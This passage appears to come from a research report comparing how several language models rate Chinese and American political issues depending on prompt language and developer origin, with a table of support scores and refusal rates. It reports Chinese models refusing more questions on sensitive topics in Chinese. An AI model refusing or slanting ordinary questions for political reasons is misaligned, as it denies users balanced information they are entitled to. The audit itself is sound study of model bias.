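Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of texts with rating i in the two sets. D is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they diverge. D averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between models of different origin, so language mattered slightly more overall. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, while origin mattered more than language on many American ones.

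The published ratings show whether a model became friendlier or more hostile, which the divergence can't show because it has no direction. The table gives the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | Chinese issues, in English | Chinese issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
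| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On Chinese issues, all four models became much more supportive when they wrote in Chinese. On American issues, the two American models also became more supportive in Chinese, but the two Chinese models became more critical. Lim and Röttger summarise their results as Chinese prompts favouring China and disfavouring the United States, but the part about the United States is true only of the Chinese models. If all four had learned from the same Chinese text in the same way, their answers should have shifted in the same direction. The Chinese developers must have done something different, either in their choice of text or in post-training.

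Support for an issue isn't always support for a country. For example, the American issues include closer ties between China and Russia against the United States, and praise for those ties isn't pro-American. Translation probably also explains some of the shifts. In English, "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert meddling, but the Chinese version sounds closer to a neutral effort to gain influence abroad. This issue was among those with the largest language gaps for three of the models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms can shift a model's answers even within one language.

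These results don't match Pan and Xu's finding that origin matters much more than language, probably mainly because Pan and Xu counted refusals and Lim and Röttger measured support. But the refusal rates differ too. On Chinese issues, DeepSeek-V3 refused 0.5% of Lim and Röttger's prompts in English and 3.7% in Chinese, and Qwen-3 refused 1.7% and 5.3%. The American models stayed between 0.9% and 1.6%, so the Chinese models' refusals stood out only in Chinese, although all these rates are low. A request to write a novel about Chinese technology policy is much less likely to trigger a refusal than a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

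### Which causes fit which results

The legal duties of Chinese developers best explain the refusals, their concentration on topics such as democratic movements, and the answers that a service hides after the model has written them. *R1dacted* (2025), which studies topics that DeepSeek-R1 censors and other models don't, also points to choices that DeepSeek made during training or alignment. Chinese law can't explain why GPT, Claude and Grok models describe China more favorably in Chinese, since their developers don't have to follow it.

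Ordinary differences between language communities could explain that. People everywhere write about their own country for readers who live there, and many Chinese writers are sincerely patriotic. But if patriotism were the whole explanation, models should also favour Norway's government in Norwegian and Denmark's in Danish, and in countries with a free press the national language gave governments little or no advantage. Citizens of democracies may be more used to criticising their governments in print, and models trained on their writing may reproduce that criticism. It is hard to treat this as an alternative to state influence, because a government that punishes criticism changes what its citizens write.

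State influence on text accounts for more of the language results than any other single cause. It is consistent with the copied wording in CulturaX, the phrases that commercial models have memorised and the pattern across countries, and the experiment with Llama 2 shows that such text can change a model's answers. The audits don't separate the effect of articles that governments plant from the effect of criticism that they suppress, and they don't show that anyone intended to influence the models. Good Authority's article says there is no evidence that governments deliberately tried to do so in the past, though it predicts that they will try.

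The state's text is a poor explanation for the refusals in English and for DeepSeek V4 Pro's praise of China in English, unless DeepSeek chose its English training data very differently from its American rivals. Post-training could explain both, and could also have tilted the Chinese models' answers against the United States in Lim and Röttger's test. Post-training is less likely to have caused the language gap in American models. If developers had trained those models to be balanced mainly in English, their Chinese answers about Britain and the United States should also have been less balanced, but those answers showed no consistent tilt.

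Post-training can still change the size of the gap. Waight and colleagues suggest that a company could remove it through extensive fine-tuning or by translating prompts behind the scenes. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less state influence, because a model can also close the gap by repeating the government's views in English, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did.
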